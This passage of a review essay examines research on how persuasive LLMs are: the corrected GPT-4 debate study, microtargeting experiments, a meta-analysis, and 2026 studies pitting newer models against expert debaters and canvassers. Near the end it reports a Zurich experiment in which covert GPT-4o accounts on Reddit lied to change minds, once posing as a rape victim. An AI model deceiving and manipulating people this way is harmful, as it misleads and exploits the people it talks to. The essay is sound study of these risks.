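Some of these errors appear in research papers. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that GPT-4 beat a human in "roughly two-thirds of trials", which ignores the ties. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), released the month after the correction, treats the 81.2% figure as the gain from personalization, but it is personalized GPT-4's lead over human debaters.

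The experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) were more careful with the numbers but differed in emphasis. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School thought the study confirmed "with solid data" that LLMs could manipulate and misinform people on a large scale, and expected the result to hold in Spain. David Losada, a computer scientist, stressed the restricted setting and unrepresentative sample, and doubted that a real persuader could easily learn someone's ethnicity or politics. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia wanted tests of other models and of the more usual case in which an LLM learns about a user as they talk.

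All three were responding to the uncorrected article. Losada took the results to suggest that GPT-4 becomes more persuasive when it has personal information, and Carrasco-Farré's worry about automated microtargeting depends on the same idea. After the correction, the debate experiment supports this idea only weakly, so the evidence from other experiments matters more.

### Whether personal data helps

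In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts tested demographic tailoring on 8,587 Americans. Everyone outside the control group read one GPT-4 message of about 200 words on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. GPT-4 wrote some messages with no information about the reader and tailored others to one to nine of the reader's attributes. Another group read messages tailored to attributes they didn't have.

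Tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points over the control group and generic ones by 6.20, but the difference between them was not significant (P = 0.226). On two of the four issues, however, the generic messages did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 nine attributes instead of one made no detectable difference. Messages based on false attributes raised support by 3.12 points, significantly less than the generic messages but not significantly less than the correctly tailored ones.

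Teeny and Matz, who study personalized persuasion, argued in a letter to the journal that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that simple demographics were the wrong basis for tailoring because psychological traits work better. Their evidence came partly from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which found across four studies with 1,788 participants that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones.

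Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted that the tailoring had been slight and denied having concluded that personalization can't work. But they found the point about demographics "puzzling", because party, race and age shape political attitudes and are the information campaigns actually have. They also said they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, participants rated how persuasive an advertisement seemed to them. Such ratings can be misleading. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's style altered people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

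If Teeny and Matz are right about demographics, their objection also applies to the debate experiment, because nearly all of the six facts that Salvi and his co-authors gave GPT-4 are on Hackenburg and Margetts's list.

Hackenburg and Margetts thought that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both formats with GPT-4 in two experiments, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on schools (1,819). GPT-4 sent participants a generic message or one tailored to their background, or held a six-turn conversation in which it either argued with them or interviewed them to draw out their own reasons for changing their mind. Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, though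 the experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points.

The experiments by Argyle and colleagues isolate the effect of tailoring only for single messages. GPT-4 had the participant's background data in all the six-turn conversations, so there was no matching conversation without the data. Still, a conversation with personal data was about as persuasive as a single generic message, which would be surprising if personalized dialogue had a large benefit.

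The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 LLMs about a political position. The researchers personalized the models in three ways. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons for it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such information, or used it in a second model that chose the most persuasive of several candidate replies. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts about each person.

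Without personalization, the effect was 8.5 percentage points. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), averaged over all three methods, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Prompting the model to give people new information added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

Personalization does seem to help, but it accounts for about a twentieth of the total effect. If final opinions among people who start with the same opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 101-point scale, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 4% higher odds. The corrected debate result is compatible with this, since its interval includes an effect that small as well as much larger ones.

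None of these experiments used a debate, which could affect how much a profile helps. In an ordinary chat, people explain what they think, so a model without a profile can still respond to their real concerns. Participants in the debate experiment wrote for a side they had been assigned, so GPT-4 learned less about them from their arguments, and a profile might have helped it more. This is speculation, because none of these experiments compared the two formats. The later experiments do have an advantage over the debates, because their researchers told the LLM to persuade people whether or not it had personal data, while Salvi and his co-authors gave that instruction only to personalized GPT-4.

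Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, used a format closer to the original study's. Their participants debated GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in three stages, an introduction, a rebuttal and a conclusion, but argued for the side they favoured. The personalized version was given five demographic facts and the results of a short personality test. It moved people towards its side in 34.0% of debates, compared with 42.7% for a version told to persuade but not given that information. Timm and colleagues noticed that the personalized version used much of its space to empathize and restate the opponent's view, which left less room for facts.

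With only 33 participants, the margins of error were about 17 percentage points either way, so the experiment can't show whether personalization helped or hurt. It also included no debates between humans, so it isn't a replication of the main result.

Results outside politics are mixed as well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies on charity appeals. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both.

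### Whether AI out-persuades people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. It pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The pooled estimate was a Hedges' $g$ of 0.02 (95% CI −0.048 to 0.093). Hedges' $g$ is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and positive values here favour the LLM.

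However, results varied between studies, and Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance. LLMs can therefore do much better or worse than people in some settings, even though the average difference is near zero. Personalized GPT-4's advantage over human debaters in the Salvi et al. study converts to roughly 0.3 standard deviations, far above the pooled figure.

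The debate experiment supplied two of the twelve estimates in the meta-analysis, one with personal data and one without, and was the only included study to use personalization. Five of the other estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven of the twelve involved a single message with no chance to reply. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why the results differed by including the model, the format and the subject in one analysis. It estimated that conversations were more persuasive than single messages, but also that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Twelve estimates are too few to separate the effects of three factors, and the researchers warn of overfitting.

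The meta-analysis provides little evidence about newer models because its search ended on 22 May 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four experiments, UK participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the position again. The researchers made the human side much stronger than in the GPT-4 debates.

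| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | AI's lead, in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, 3 hours of practice | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
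| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and they also chose the issues. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this training, they used more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

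The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and message length. It normally replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, the difference in persuasiveness was 0.0 points (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

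Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage over experts comes from the quantity of information it can deliver. The effects of limiting speed and length are good evidence for this because the researchers assigned the limits at random. The role of factual claims is less certain because the evidence for it is a correlation between group averages.

In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 wrote less than its human counterparts but was still more persuasive when it had personal data about its opponents. The amount it wrote therefore can't explain its advantage.

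The difference in human opponents may reconcile the two findings. The slowed-down AI tied with coached champions, who moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with a control conversation, while random Prolific workers moved them by 4.7. These figures suggest that even a slow, brief AI would have beaten ordinary workers by about 5 points, although Hackenburg and colleagues report no direct comparison. The people who debated GPT-4 were much more like the ordinary workers than like the champions. An LLM may need only decent, short arguments to beat people like them, but a large number of facts to beat experts.

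### Laboratory effects and ordinary life

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinion. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

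These effects faded. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The GPT-4 debates had no such follow-up.

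In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI wins such experiments but doubts that they reflect its influence in the world. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a median person and a median professional. If AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, Linch would expect to see more of its effects by now. The donations in the experiments also involved less than a pound, so they may reveal little about larger decisions.

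Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, holding attention and shaping what whole groups believe, and a 14-minute text conversation tests none of these. An AI could outperform every canvasser in such a conversation and still be a mediocre persuader by Linch's definition.

Hackenburg and colleagues share some of these doubts. They paid their participants, and long conversations about policy are hard to arrange with people who haven't agreed to them. A message's reach may also matter more than its persuasiveness. But they point to reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, so the setting isn't purely artificial.

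Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce, and one of the few examples is ethically troubling. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. They also lied, in one case by posing as a rape victim. Linch thinks the deception makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. But unlike most people who read about politics online, the forum's users had asked to be challenged.

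Even a small effect could matter if people talk to chatbots about politics every week. Repeated conversations might renew the effect before it fades, or people might learn to discount what the chatbots tell them. Hackenburg and colleagues held most of their conversations months before the follow-up. They did not test the effect of repeated conversations and list it as a question for future work.
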